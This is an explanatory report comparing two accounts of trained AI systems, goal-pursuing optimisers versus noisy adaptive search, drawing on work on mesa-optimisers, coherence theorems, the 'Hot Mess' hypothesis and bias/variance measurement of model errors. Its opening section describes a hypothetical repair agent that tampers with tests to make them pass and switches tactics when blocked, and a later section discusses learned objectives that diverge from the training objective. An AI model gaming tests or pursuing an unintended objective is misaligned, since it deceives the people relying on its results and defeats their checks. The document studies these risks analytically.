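# Do large trained AI systems behave as optimisers or as noisy adaptive search?

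## The two descriptions and what each predicts

A trained AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Engineers choose a score, then run a procedure that uses a great deal of data to adjust the weights and improve the score. The resulting system can answer questions, write software or operate a computer for hours, and researchers disagree about how best to describe its behaviour. One description is that it is an optimiser, which works towards some outcome and changes its behaviour to get around obstacles. The other is that it works by noisy adaptive search, using small and partly random steps, local feedback and learned habits that serve no single end.

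The two descriptions predict different kinds of failure. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody intended with actions that further no goal, which it likens to industrial accidents. Suppose a company uses an AI system to repair faulty software. An optimiser whose real objective is to make the tests pass will tamper with the tests whenever that is the easiest way, and if someone blocks one form of tampering, it will turn to another. A noisy searcher may delete the wrong file on one run in fifty and do the job properly on the rest. Running the job several times and comparing the results protects against the stray deletion but not against the tampering.

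### How training and sampling work

The standard way to adjust a model is gradient descent. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a small example, a program that finds the square root of two. The program holds one number, x, and tries to minimise a score, (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of two. It starts at x = 1, computes the slope of the score there, which is −4, and moves x downhill by a thousandth of that amount, to 1.004. It repeats this step until the slope is almost zero, at about x = 1.414. Training a large network works the same way, except that it adjusts billions of numbers instead of one, and the score is the model's error on a batch of examples. For a language model, the error usually measures how badly the model predicted the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

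Reinforcement learning trains a system using a reward, without a correct answer to copy. Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio (2025), in *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis*, used it to train simulated particles to find a small target. The *state* is what a particle currently senses, the *action* is to keep its current mode of movement or switch to the other one, and the *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A particle earns a reward when it reaches the target, and the learning rule shifts the probabilities towards the choices that led there. About 0.6% of the particles found the target under the starting policy. After a million episodes, particles that could sense only whether they had just moved closer found it about 99% of the time. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before they answer.

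Chance also enters after training. A language model outputs only a probability for each possible next token, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). A separate routine then draws one token according to those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. With a different seed, the number that starts the random generator, the same model can give a different answer to the same question.

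An AI agent is a model run in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run some code, and the surrounding program carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A task may take hundreds of these turns, and an unlucky draw early on becomes part of the situation that every later turn starts from.

### Optimisers by behaviour

People call a system an optimiser because of either what it does or how it works inside, and a system can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other.

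Flint's essay defines an optimising system by its behaviour. Such a system moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it along the way. A crew building a house qualifies because it will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap does not qualify either, because it keeps water in but has no tendency to bring back water that has got out.

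The square-root program passes this test, but Flint's claim that someone can overwrite x in the middle of a run and still get the same answer is only partly true. The score (x² − 2)² has another minimum at −1.414, and overwriting x with −1 sends the program there, because a procedure that follows the local slope ends up at the minimum of whichever basin it is in. So the basin around 1.414 is at most half as wide as the essay suggests.

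*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares ways of predicting what a system will do. We can predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts, or more easily from its design, by assuming that it will ring when it is set to ring. For a chess computer, it is easier still to assume a rational player, work out what that player should believe and want in the position, and expect the move that best serves those wants. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and argues that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. But he also applies the stance to thermostats, apple trees and even lightning, which, in an electrician's phrase, wants to find the best way to ground. A successful prediction from goals is therefore weak evidence that a system has goals until we have checked whether a prediction without goals would have done as well.

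Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned that question into a calculation. A *device*, in their terms, is a rule that maps the present situation to an action. An *agent* is a goal together with a policy that takes the best action for that goal, apart from a certain fraction of slips. The calculation averages, over all the devices under consideration, the probability that each gives to the observed actions, and calls the result M_d. It does the same over all the agents to get M_g. If the two classes start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

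P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tried this on a triangle moving about a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted to the cell in front and the last move, and the agents' possible goals were the balloons. The test classified running in circles as a device and a straight run to the magenta balloon as an agent, at odds of more than 900 to 1. It also classified a clumsy trip to the blue balloon as an agent, even though the trip took 66 steps instead of the 36 needed, because that balloon was so hard to reach by simple reactions. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the agent description explained the path overwhelmingly better if agents were allowed to switch goals, but the device description was better if they were not.

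The verdict therefore depends on which goals and devices the tester thought to include. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse that runs towards cheese, whose goal could be cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that such measurements show how well a formal model fits a system and reveal no objective property of the system. They are right that no list of goals is final, but someone predicting what the mouse will do when its usual passage is closed still needs the model that fits best, checked on new conditions.

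In this report, an optimiser is a system whose behaviour is best predicted by one objective, meaning the quantity or outcome that the behaviour is said to push towards. The system reaches that objective from many starting points, and takes new routes when something blocks the old ones. This definition is narrower than Flint's, which also includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

### Optimisers by mechanism

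Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, go by how the thing works inside. For them a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. They hold that input-output behaviour cannot establish this. The bottle cap fails here too, but for a different reason. A designer searched among possible caps; the cap itself searches through nothing. (A trained model that does run such a search is what they call a mesa-optimiser.)

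A system can fit the behavioural definition of an optimiser better than the mechanistic one, or the reverse. The policy network in AlphaGo, the Go program, picks a move directly from the position and plays at a high level even without the look-ahead search that normally accompanies it. Orseau and colleagues observe that "it wants to win at the game of go" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. The network is therefore close to an optimiser in its behaviour, but not in its mechanism unless its layers contain a search that nobody built in. Gradient descent is the opposite case. Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimiser because it searches through parameters for a better score, yet it uses only the local gradient and can settle in a poor local minimum. They also say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a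 coherent objective, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other.

It is also hard to tell which description fits by inspecting a system's internals, because many different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. In one demonstration, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which shows that a network's goal need not be recognisable from its weights. But the networks were tiny and linear, and their "goals" were only ways of sorting points into two groups, so the result provides little evidence about the internal activity of a large model at work on a problem.

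From here on "optimiser" without qualification has the behavioural sense.

### Search without a map

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the standard example of noisy adaptive search. It swims in nearly straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a more or less random direction. In plain water, a run lasts about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of that, according to Tovazzi and colleagues. Howard Berg, who worked out the strategy in 1972 by tracking single cells, describes it in Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim*. The cell sets off in a random direction. If the nutrient concentration doesn't rise, the cell tries another direction at random, and if the concentration rises, it delays the next change. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it, so the cell gradually moves towards the food.

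The cell does this using only local feedback, meaning information about whether the last small change helped, not about distant alternatives. Any system that makes small, partly random changes and keeps or drops them based on local feedback, without a view of the whole problem, is doing noisy adaptive search. Such a search typically fails by getting stuck at a local optimum, a state that no single small change improves, though better states exist elsewhere.

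The trap is worse when there is less noise. Karin and Alon (2021), in *Temporal fluctuations in chemotaxis gain implement a simulated-tempering strategy for efficient navigation*, simulated cells that differed in gain, meaning how strongly they respond to a change in concentration. High gain amounts to low noise. With one patch of food, high-gain cells did better, climbing faster and staying closer to the peak. With two patches, they got stuck at the one they found first, while low-gain cells crossed easily between patches but spread out loosely around each. When the patches are far apart, no intermediate gain works well, because the expected crossing time grows exponentially with the gain. This trade-off follows from the mathematics of the walk. Karin and Alon hypothesise that real bacteria avoid it by fluctuating between high and low gain.

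### A line with two peaks

We can work everything out in a smaller landscape, a line of positions from 0 to 100. The ground rises or falls by a quarter of a point per step. It starts at height 0 at position 0, rises to a peak of 5 at 20, falls back to 0 at 40, rises to a peak of 10 at 80, and falls to 5 at 100.

A planner with a map of the line compares all the heights and goes to 80 from any starting point. From 20, it has to give up five points before gaining any, but it does so because the map shows higher ground beyond the dip. A climber has no map, so it tries one step left or right and keeps the step if the ground is higher. Starting at 10, it climbs to 20 and stops because both neighbouring positions are lower, at 4.75. Starting at 50, it reaches 80 and looks as capable as the planner.

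Adding noise lets the climber sometimes step downward. A common rule, set out in the textbook chapter *Simulated Annealing*, always accepts an improvement and accepts a loss of d with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T sets the amount of noise. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) brought the rule into optimisation from the physics of heated matter. At T = 1, the climber accepts a downward step of a quarter point 78% of the time. But leaving the lower peak takes twenty such steps, a total loss of 5 points, which carries a weight of exp(−5), or about 0.0067. In the long run, the climber stands on the floor at 40 about once for every 148 times it stands on the peak at 20.

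If the climber tries left and right equally often, it needs on average about 10,500 tries to get from the lower peak at 20 down to the floor at 40 for the first time, and about 21,500 to reach the higher peak at 80. Going back would mean losing 10 points, which has a weight of 0.000045, so after enough time the climber is nearly always near 80. At half the temperature, leaving the lower peak is as unlikely as leaving the higher one was before. At a temperature of 10, a loss of 5 points has a weight of 0.61, so the climber moves over the whole line with little preference for either peak.

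The same climber would look stuck at 20 to an observer who watched for a hundred steps, but would seem to favour the highest ground to one who watched for a million.

### Conditions that separate them

If the lower peak is flattened so that the ground rises steadily from 0 to 80, the planner and a climber with little noise behave almost identically. Both end at 80 from every start, return after a push, and follow the peak if it shifts a few steps to one side. No record of where they finish, however long, would distinguish them. Much ordinary use of an AI system may resemble this, with a familiar task and an obvious next improvement at every point. Good performance there is weak evidence for either description, so a useful test has to include an obstacle, such as the lower peak, on the way to the best result.

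The simplest thing to vary is the random seed, across many runs that all start at 10. The planner finishes at 80 every time. The climber at T = 1, with a limit of 20,000 tries, reaches the higher peak in some runs but not in others. This variation counts against a single well-pursued objective, but consistent results do not prove one, because a climber with no noise stops at 20 on every run. So an error that repeats on every run may come from a stuck search as easily as from a wrong goal. A planner's results can also vary if it carries out its plans unsteadily or has two equally good peaks to choose from.

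Varying the starting point reveals a stuck search. On the line of 101 positions, a noiseless climber ends at 20 from any of the 40 positions below the dip and at 80 from any of the 60 above it, whereas the planner ends at the same position wherever it starts. For a language model, the starting point might be the wording of a question, the order of the examples in it, or the state of the files when an agent starts work.

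Blocking a route is a more demanding test. If a wall stands at 60, a bridge joins the two ends of the line at 0 and 100, and both systems start at 50, the climber goes up to 59 and stays against the wall, at height 4.75. The planner turns round and moves away from its destination for fifty steps, down through the dip, over the lower peak and down again to 0, then crosses the bridge and reaches 80 from the far side. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett describes rational agency in similar terms, as a pattern that asserts itself while "absorbing physical perturbations". In Flint's physical version, a barrier stops a ball from rolling down a valley, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lifts it over.

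In the last condition, the goal moves. After both systems settle at 80, the peaks are swapped, so that the height of 10 is at 20 and the height of 5 is at 80. A planner with an up-to-date map walks back to 20. The climber stays, because 80 is still higher than its neighbours. A system that merely has a habit of walking to 80 also stays, but the tester can distinguish it from the climber by shifting the nearby peak five steps, since only the climber will follow. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition of agency from Kenton and colleagues that rests on a similar test, in which an agent would change its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. Awareness matters in practice because a planner with an old map also stays at 80, so the tester has to make sure that the system has received information about the change.

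None of these conditions is decisive alone, partly because a searcher can have a rule for escaping traps. The simulated swimmer in *Learning to Navigate in Chemical Fields Without A Map* (2025) climbs to a local maximum and then wanders randomly around it, which gives it a chance of finding a higher one. It would pass some two-peak tests without a map. It would have more trouble with a distant peak or a long detour, especially in landscapes with many peaks.

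### Degrees and levels

The planner and the climber are the ends of a range. *The ground of optimization* treats the step from the rolling ball to the ball with a robot as a continuous increase in the kinds of disturbance that the system can absorb, and an AI system can fall anywhere along that range. It might plan well over five steps and rely on trial and error beyond them, or work around a locked file but not a missing one. A tester can hope to establish which description predicts the system's behaviour better, and under which conditions.

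Both descriptions can also be true of the same system at different levels. For example, Tovazzi and colleagues trained particles over a million episodes, and the training pushed towards one quantity, the reward for finding the target. The most successful particles were local searchers that reacted to a single bit of information about whether they had just moved closer. Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar contrast in biology, though they caution against relying too heavily on the analogy. Evolution selects for reproductive success, and it produced both plants, which carry out fixed heuristics, and humans, who pursue goals of their own and sometimes decide against having children.

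An AI agent also has levels of this kind. A single reply may come from habit, while the loop around the model tries one repair after another and keeps whatever passes the tests, which is noisy adaptive search. A company that runs a thousand such loops and uses only the best result may look like an optimiser from outside. A verdict on one level does not carry over to the others, so researchers have to decide before testing whether they are studying the training process, the single reply, the agent's whole run or the group of agents.

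## Reasons to expect one or the other before testing

Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents and devices were equally likely before the triangle made its first move. For someone with good reason to think that only one system in a hundred is an agent, evidence of 900 to 1 in favour of an agent would leave odds of only about 9 to 1. Several theoretical arguments favour one description before any testing, some based on the mechanism inside a trained model and others on its behaviour.

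### Search as a compact policy

Hubinger and colleagues give the best-known reason to expect a search inside the model, an argument from compression. A hard task calls for complicated behaviour, training tends to favour simple models, and a search is a simple way to produce complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimiser and the score it improves the base objective. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that runs its own search, and the objective of that search is the mesa-objective.

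A program that directs delivery vans in a city with 1,000 junctions could use a table of the best next turn for every pair of current junction and destination, which would have 999,000 entries. A search program would need only the street map and a short procedure for comparing routes. If a street closes, someone can delete it from the map and the search will route around it, whereas the table needs a new entry for every journey that used the street. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a search inside a trained model can pick up the important features of its surroundings while it runs, so training does not have to store them all beforehand.

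The mesa-objective may differ from the base objective, because training scores only what the model does on the training examples. Suppose that every depot in the van program's training data stands beside the river. A search for the depot and a search for the nearest riverside yard then earn the same score, and nobody can tell them apart until the company builds a depot inland. (Whether a model trained on reward comes to pursue the reward itself is a separate question.)

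Ivan Vendrov's essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) disputes the assumption that a preference for simple programs is a preference for short ones. The usual measure of a program's complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of its shortest version and ignores running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably about the shortest sorting program there is, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Human programmers prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, for which Vendrov suggests at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search would use some of these resources, which could otherwise go to a better direct policy. The table of turns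 is long, but it gives an answer in one step, and a network with billions of weights has plenty of room for tables.

One commenter defended the link between training and short descriptions by arguing that more settings of the weights produce simple behaviours than complicated ones, so a process that starts from random weights is more likely to end at a simple behaviour. Vendrov answered that gradient descent finds functions that are small by a certain mathematical measure, which is not the same as having a short description. But the proof he linked covers logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network, so the exchange did not settle what happens in large networks.

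Vendrov also acknowledges that search may still prevail in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as a maze that changes at random every time, or if future training methods tightly limit how much information a model can store, as the genome limits what evolution can pass on. His argument doesn't apply to control. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and reacts to the difference without considering alternatives, and a network could learn much more elaborate behaviour of the same kind. Vendrov's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that models are optimisers by mechanism, but even if he is right, they could still be optimisers in their behaviour.

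The comments also make the distinction between searching and not searching less sharp. One reader expected networks to learn many rules of thumb and a short search guided by them, and Vendrov agreed that search comes in degrees. With its look-ahead switched on, the game program AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of positions before a move, while AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, very likely considers few or none. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that listing candidates is only the crudest way to search. He uses "general search" to mean anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good plan, and people who are good at this spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies.

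I think Wentworth's objection is the best reply to Vendrov, because a search that compares a few dozen well-chosen candidates might need only a modest amount of computation.

Models can also use more computation per answer than they could in 2022. Vendrov's limits apply to a single pass through the network, and a model that reasons in writing makes a new pass for every token. Hägele and colleagues note that backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of thought and tries another, has emerged during the training of such models. This is search by most definitions, but it happens in the written text and shows little about what happens within a single pass.

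### Choices that lose money

A different argument for optimisers starts from choices and ignores mechanism. It uses the idea of a utility function, a single score for outcomes such that the chooser prefers whichever outcome scores higher. Suppose an automated buyer rents computing capacity from one of three suppliers, A, B and C. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, in each case by enough to pay $1 to switch. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need

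u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which makes u(A) larger than itself. A broker can exploit this. The buyer holds a contract with C and pays $1 to move to B, $1 to move to A, and $1 to move back to C. It now has the contract it started with and $3 less, and a hundred rounds cost it $300. Economists call this a money pump.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the idea to gambles. They proved that if a person's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function for which that person always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. People who expect advanced AI systems to be optimisers often add that a very capable system will have lost any inconsistencies that others could exploit, and so will look like a maximiser of expected utility.

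One of the theorem's conditions is completeness, which means that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* argues that violating this condition need not lead to losses. Suppose the buyer cannot rank A against B, because the contracts differ in too many ways, and cannot rank B against A with a $1 surcharge either. It might swap A for B, then B for the more expensive A, and lose a dollar. But it can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. The buyer then cannot be money-pumped, even though no utility function describes it. A critic of the essay replies that the theorems are real and that rejecting them takes a stronger case against completeness. Still, the buyer's rule works in this example, so a system that cannot be money-pumped does not necessarily have a single score for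 everything.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection, which is that any system can be described as a perfect utility maximiser. For example, a robot whose motors are wired to a random number generator only twitches, but it gets the maximum score under a utility function that gives one point whenever the robot does what it would in fact do after that particular history, and nothing otherwise. If the robot's life can end, the function must also give no points after the first departure from that behaviour, because otherwise the robot could score more by departing once to avoid being switched off.

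*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* presents Shah's argument as a deduction. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts the deduction as technically sound but argues that Shah overlooks a connection between the coherence theorem and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

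The construction depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is the buyer's final contract and bank balance for the day, switching in a circle is a loss. If an outcome is the entire history, the buyer may like histories with a lot of switching, in which case it has lost nothing it values. Any behaviour fits some utility function over histories, so assuming that a system has such a function doesn't rule out any behaviour.

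Shah describes the theorem's real use as compression. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so recording an arbitrary chooser's choices takes 45 entries, while a consistent chooser's choices can be recorded as one ranking of the ten. A tester can check for this consistency by working out a ranking from some of the pairs, which should then predict the choices in the others. The function that rewards the robot for whatever it does is no use for prediction, because applying it requires already knowing what the robot will do.

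*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues against Shah that coherence arguments do create some pressure towards goals. Training is the most obvious place to look for this pressure, because many reinforcement learning tasks score a system on its results. A policy that goes round in circles scores lower than one that does not, and training tends to remove it. This is a good reason to expect some consistency, but it comes from how developers train their systems and not from the coherence theorem. Shah accepts reasons of this kind and thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. The pressure should also be uneven, so a model may choose consistently where inconsistency lowered its training score but remain inconsistent about matters that never affected the score.

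### Long and unfamiliar tasks

The demands of useful work are another reason to expect optimisers. Commenters on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of Hägele and colleagues, argue that solving a new problem means breaking it into parts and keeping the work on all of them directed at the same end. Companies want systems that can do this for long stretches, and they measure and train for it. Arithmetic supports the commenters' argument. A system that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps, and never repairs one, completes a task of 100 steps 37% of the time and a task of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Long tasks therefore require either extremely reliable steps or some way to recover from mistakes.

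But local feedback can be enough to correct mistakes. An agent that tests every edit can undo the bad ones, and if the tests measure progress at every stage of the work, it needs no plan. A plan helps when results have to get worse before they improve, for example when a better design breaks the tests for fifty edits before it starts to work. It also helps when mistakes are permanent. Hägele and colleagues point out that random variation usually builds up over a run unless something corrects it, and that actions in the real world often cannot be reversed. A system that gets only one attempt must plan to succeed, but that does not guarantee that training has taught it to plan.

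A system can also be good at long tasks without having one purpose behind all of them. Another commenter on the critique gives the example of a student who learns a mathematics textbook superficially. The student can now solve the problems in it but has not connected them with anything else, and so has become more capable but less well integrated. The same commenter thinks that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. The argument from long tasks therefore gives much more reason to expect one objective within a single run of an agent than across a thousand different runs.

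### Optimisers among all possible systems

Hägele and colleagues argue in the other direction. They treat a language model as a dynamical system, a rule that turns the present state into the next one. The state is the text so far, and each new token changes it. They write that systems that act as optimisers of a fixed loss are "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, which means that a random draw would practically never produce one. They conclude that AI systems will not act as optimisers without considerable effort, and that training them to do so should be no easier than training in any other property.

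*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* includes a passage, written by the model Claude Opus 4.5, replying to the argument that optimisers are measure zero among all possible systems. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic are also measure zero, yet language models do both. Developers use a training process that pushes very hard towards useful behaviour rather than picking systems at random, so the proportion of optimisers among all possible systems is the wrong place to start.

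Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, agreed with this reply and said it was the point. He argued that nearly every interesting property is measure zero, and that developers nearly always have to work hard to get it. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument of little use for prediction. It is a reason not to assume that a model becomes an optimiser automatically, but the same reason applies to noisy adaptive search, since a random system would not keep helpful changes and drop the others either.

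The claim also depends on requiring a system to meet the conditions exactly. A dart has no chance of hitting a line exactly, but on a board one metre square it has about one chance in 500 of landing within a millimetre of a line across the middle. An optimiser in the behavioural sense can make slips, so it only has to come close. Coming close is still very unlikely by chance if a system has to meet many conditions at once. For ten independent conditions as strict as landing within a millimetre of the line, the probability is about 1 in 10²⁷, and according to the paper's accompanying blog post, the number of conditions often grows exponentially with the size of the space. But these probabilities are for a system drawn at random, and experiments are needed to show how far training can go towards meeting the conditions.

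### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein had proposed the broader hypothesis in a 2023 essay that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He pointed to people, who are clever but constantly undermine their own plans, and to language models, whose odd behaviour often depends on the exact wording of a prompt or on the random seed. He argued that if the hypothesis is right, a superintelligent system is unlikely to pursue one wrong goal relentlessly.

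To test the hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He did not tell the raters the hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each one. In the averaged rankings, greater intelligence went with lower coherence among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

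The disagreement about coherence may come from the question, which was worded in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on the critique of the 2026 paper objects that these are different things. The first two suggest something that wants one simple, definite outcome, which would explain why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. The third concerns whether the parts of a system work against each other, and a system with many complicated goals could still do very well on it.

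A thermostat is easy to describe, but it has only one response to cold. If someone leaves a window open and the heater cannot keep up, the thermostat cannot find another way to warm the room, but a person can close the window. If we define an optimiser by its behaviour, the person is the better one, although the person's goals are harder to list. Sohl-Dickstein raised the related possibility that observers may judge cleverer creatures less coherent because they understand fewer of those creatures' actions.

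The way the organisations were chosen may also have created some of the correlation. People asked for examples tend to think of prominent ones. If an organisation can become prominent by being either clever or single-minded, the prominent ones that lack one quality will usually have the other. The two qualities would then look negatively correlated on the list even if they were unrelated among organisations in general. The survey shows how a few experts use the word "coherent", but it is weak evidence about how systems behave.

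The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected to the conclusion about safety. By the survey's standards, people are less coherent than amoebas, but they kill great numbers of them by pouring bleach down a drain, usually without noticing. A stronger agent can therefore destroy a weaker one without being more coherent. Incoherence would be reassuring only if it grew fast enough to cancel out the growth in power. Sohl-Dickstein's essay allows for this, since it treats an agent's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while that share falls from 80% to 40%, effective capability still rises fivefold. Gwern's objection refutes the inference that incoherent systems are harmless, but it is compatible with expecting capable systems to be incoherent.

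### What is left for measurement

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about how many alternatives a network compares before it answers, and researchers have to examine its internal activity to find out. Shah's objection means that a utility function counts as evidence only if it predicts choices that the tester did not use to construct it. Long tasks in which results must get worse before they improve, or in which a route is blocked, can show whether training has produced planners.

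Sohl-Dickstein told his critics that AI companies work hard to reduce the total number of errors but put no meaningful pressure on whether the remaining errors repeat or vary. If so, we cannot predict from what a company trained for whether a system's errors will repeat or vary, but anyone who can run the same task many times can find out.

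## Repeat the task and split the errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same each time the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes between repetitions. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

### The procedure

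The tester needs a model with fixed weights and a set of questions with known right answers. In statistics, bias and variance usually describe what happens when someone retrains a model on different data. Here the weights don't change, so the randomness comes only from the sampling and the prompt.

The model answers each question at least 30 times, with a different seed each time. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), Hägele and colleagues also varied the worked examples placed before the question, using ten random sets with three runs each. To check that 30 runs were enough, they drew repeated subsets from 100 runs of OpenAI's o3-mini. The averages over all questions settled after about 30 runs, but the figures for a single question may still change, because further runs can produce rare answers.

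The tester then writes each answer as a list of numbers, one per option, so that answer B to a four-option question becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Call this list f, call the right answer y, and call the average of f over all the runs f̄. The squared error splits exactly into two parts:

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²

error = bias² + variance

E is the average over runs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For a set of questions, the tester divides the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

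### A question with four options

Suppose that the right answer is A, and that three models each answer ten times.

| Answers in ten runs | Average answer f̄ | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A seven times; B, C and D once each | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| A three times, B seven times | (0.3, 0.7, 0, 0) | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.3 |

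For the model in the middle row, bias² is (1 − 0.7)² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. A run that answers A has a squared distance of 0.12 from the average, and a run that gives any other answer has a squared distance of 1.32, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 1.32 = 0.48.

The ratio has an awkward property, which is easiest to see when there is only one wrong option. If the model is right with probability p, the average answer is (p, 1 − p), and

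bias² = 2(1 − p)²

variance = 2p(1 − p)

error = 2(1 − p)

error-incoherence = 2p(1 − p) / 2(1 − p) = p.

So the ratio equals the model's accuracy. If a model improves from 60% to 90% on such a question, the ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.9, even though the model's answers have become steadier, with two runs disagreeing 18% of the time instead of 48%. The ratio rises because bias² falls from 0.32 to 0.02, a much larger proportional drop than the variance's fall from 0.48 to 0.18.

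With more than one wrong option, we also need q, the probability that two wrong answers to the question are the same. The same algebra then gives

error-incoherence = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)/2.

Suppose we pick one of the model's wrong answers at random and run that question again. Error-incoherence is the probability that the new answer is right, plus half the probability that it is a different wrong answer. It therefore roughly measures how much a rerun would help after a mistake.

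Splitting errors into bias and variance does not show whether the model has a goal. Suppose the correct answer is A, and on every run a model reports a 40% probability for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D. Its bias² is 0.5, its variance is 0, and its error-incoherence is 0, the score of a perfectly systematic failure. If the same model instead picks one option at random according to those probabilities, its variance is 0.7 and its error-incoherence is 0.58. Hägele and colleagues tested the leading commercial models in both formats and found the same trends. They put the stated-probability results in their main text because that format lets a model express doubt without changing its answer.

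### The version with logarithms

The main multiple-choice results use a different error, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It splits in a similar way:

E[−log f(right answer)] = D_KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[D_KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

The first term on the right corresponds to bias² and the second to variance. D_KL(a ‖ b), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of a·log(a/b) over the options and measures how poorly the distribution b approximates a. The average f̄ is now a geometric mean, computed by averaging the logarithms of each option's probabilities, exponentiating the result, and rescaling so that the options add up to 1. Since zero has no logarithm, the calculation first adds 10⁻¹² to every probability.

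When each run gives a single letter, this average puts almost all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias is close to zero and almost all the error counts as variance. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran the original code on invented answers in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. A model that is right in eight runs out of nine gets an incoherence score of 1.000, which is higher than the 0.940 for a model that picks each of three options equally often. A model that gives the same wrong answer in eight runs out of nine scores 0.125.

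They show that, for a set of questions, the ratio is roughly the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer to the question, divided by the number of wrong runs. For example, with ten questions and ten runs each, a weak model might be right eight times in ten on five questions and always give the same wrong answer to each of the others. It differs from its most common answer 10 times and is wrong 60 times, so its ratio is about 0.17. A stronger model might always be right on five questions and be right nine times in ten on the rest. It differs from its most common answer 5 times and is wrong 5 times, so its ratio is 1, even though it changes its answer half as often as the weak model.

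This is a serious problem when comparing weaker models with stronger ones, including small models with large ones. The fix is to report bias and variance separately, along with a measure that doesn't depend on the right answer, such as how often two runs disagree.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in summer 2025 on Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, all of which can reason in writing before they answer. Newer models now outperform all of them.

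The first experiment sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning and divided them into equal-sized groups. On GPQA, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model. The rise was nearly the same for every size of Qwen3, although the larger versions made fewer mistakes.

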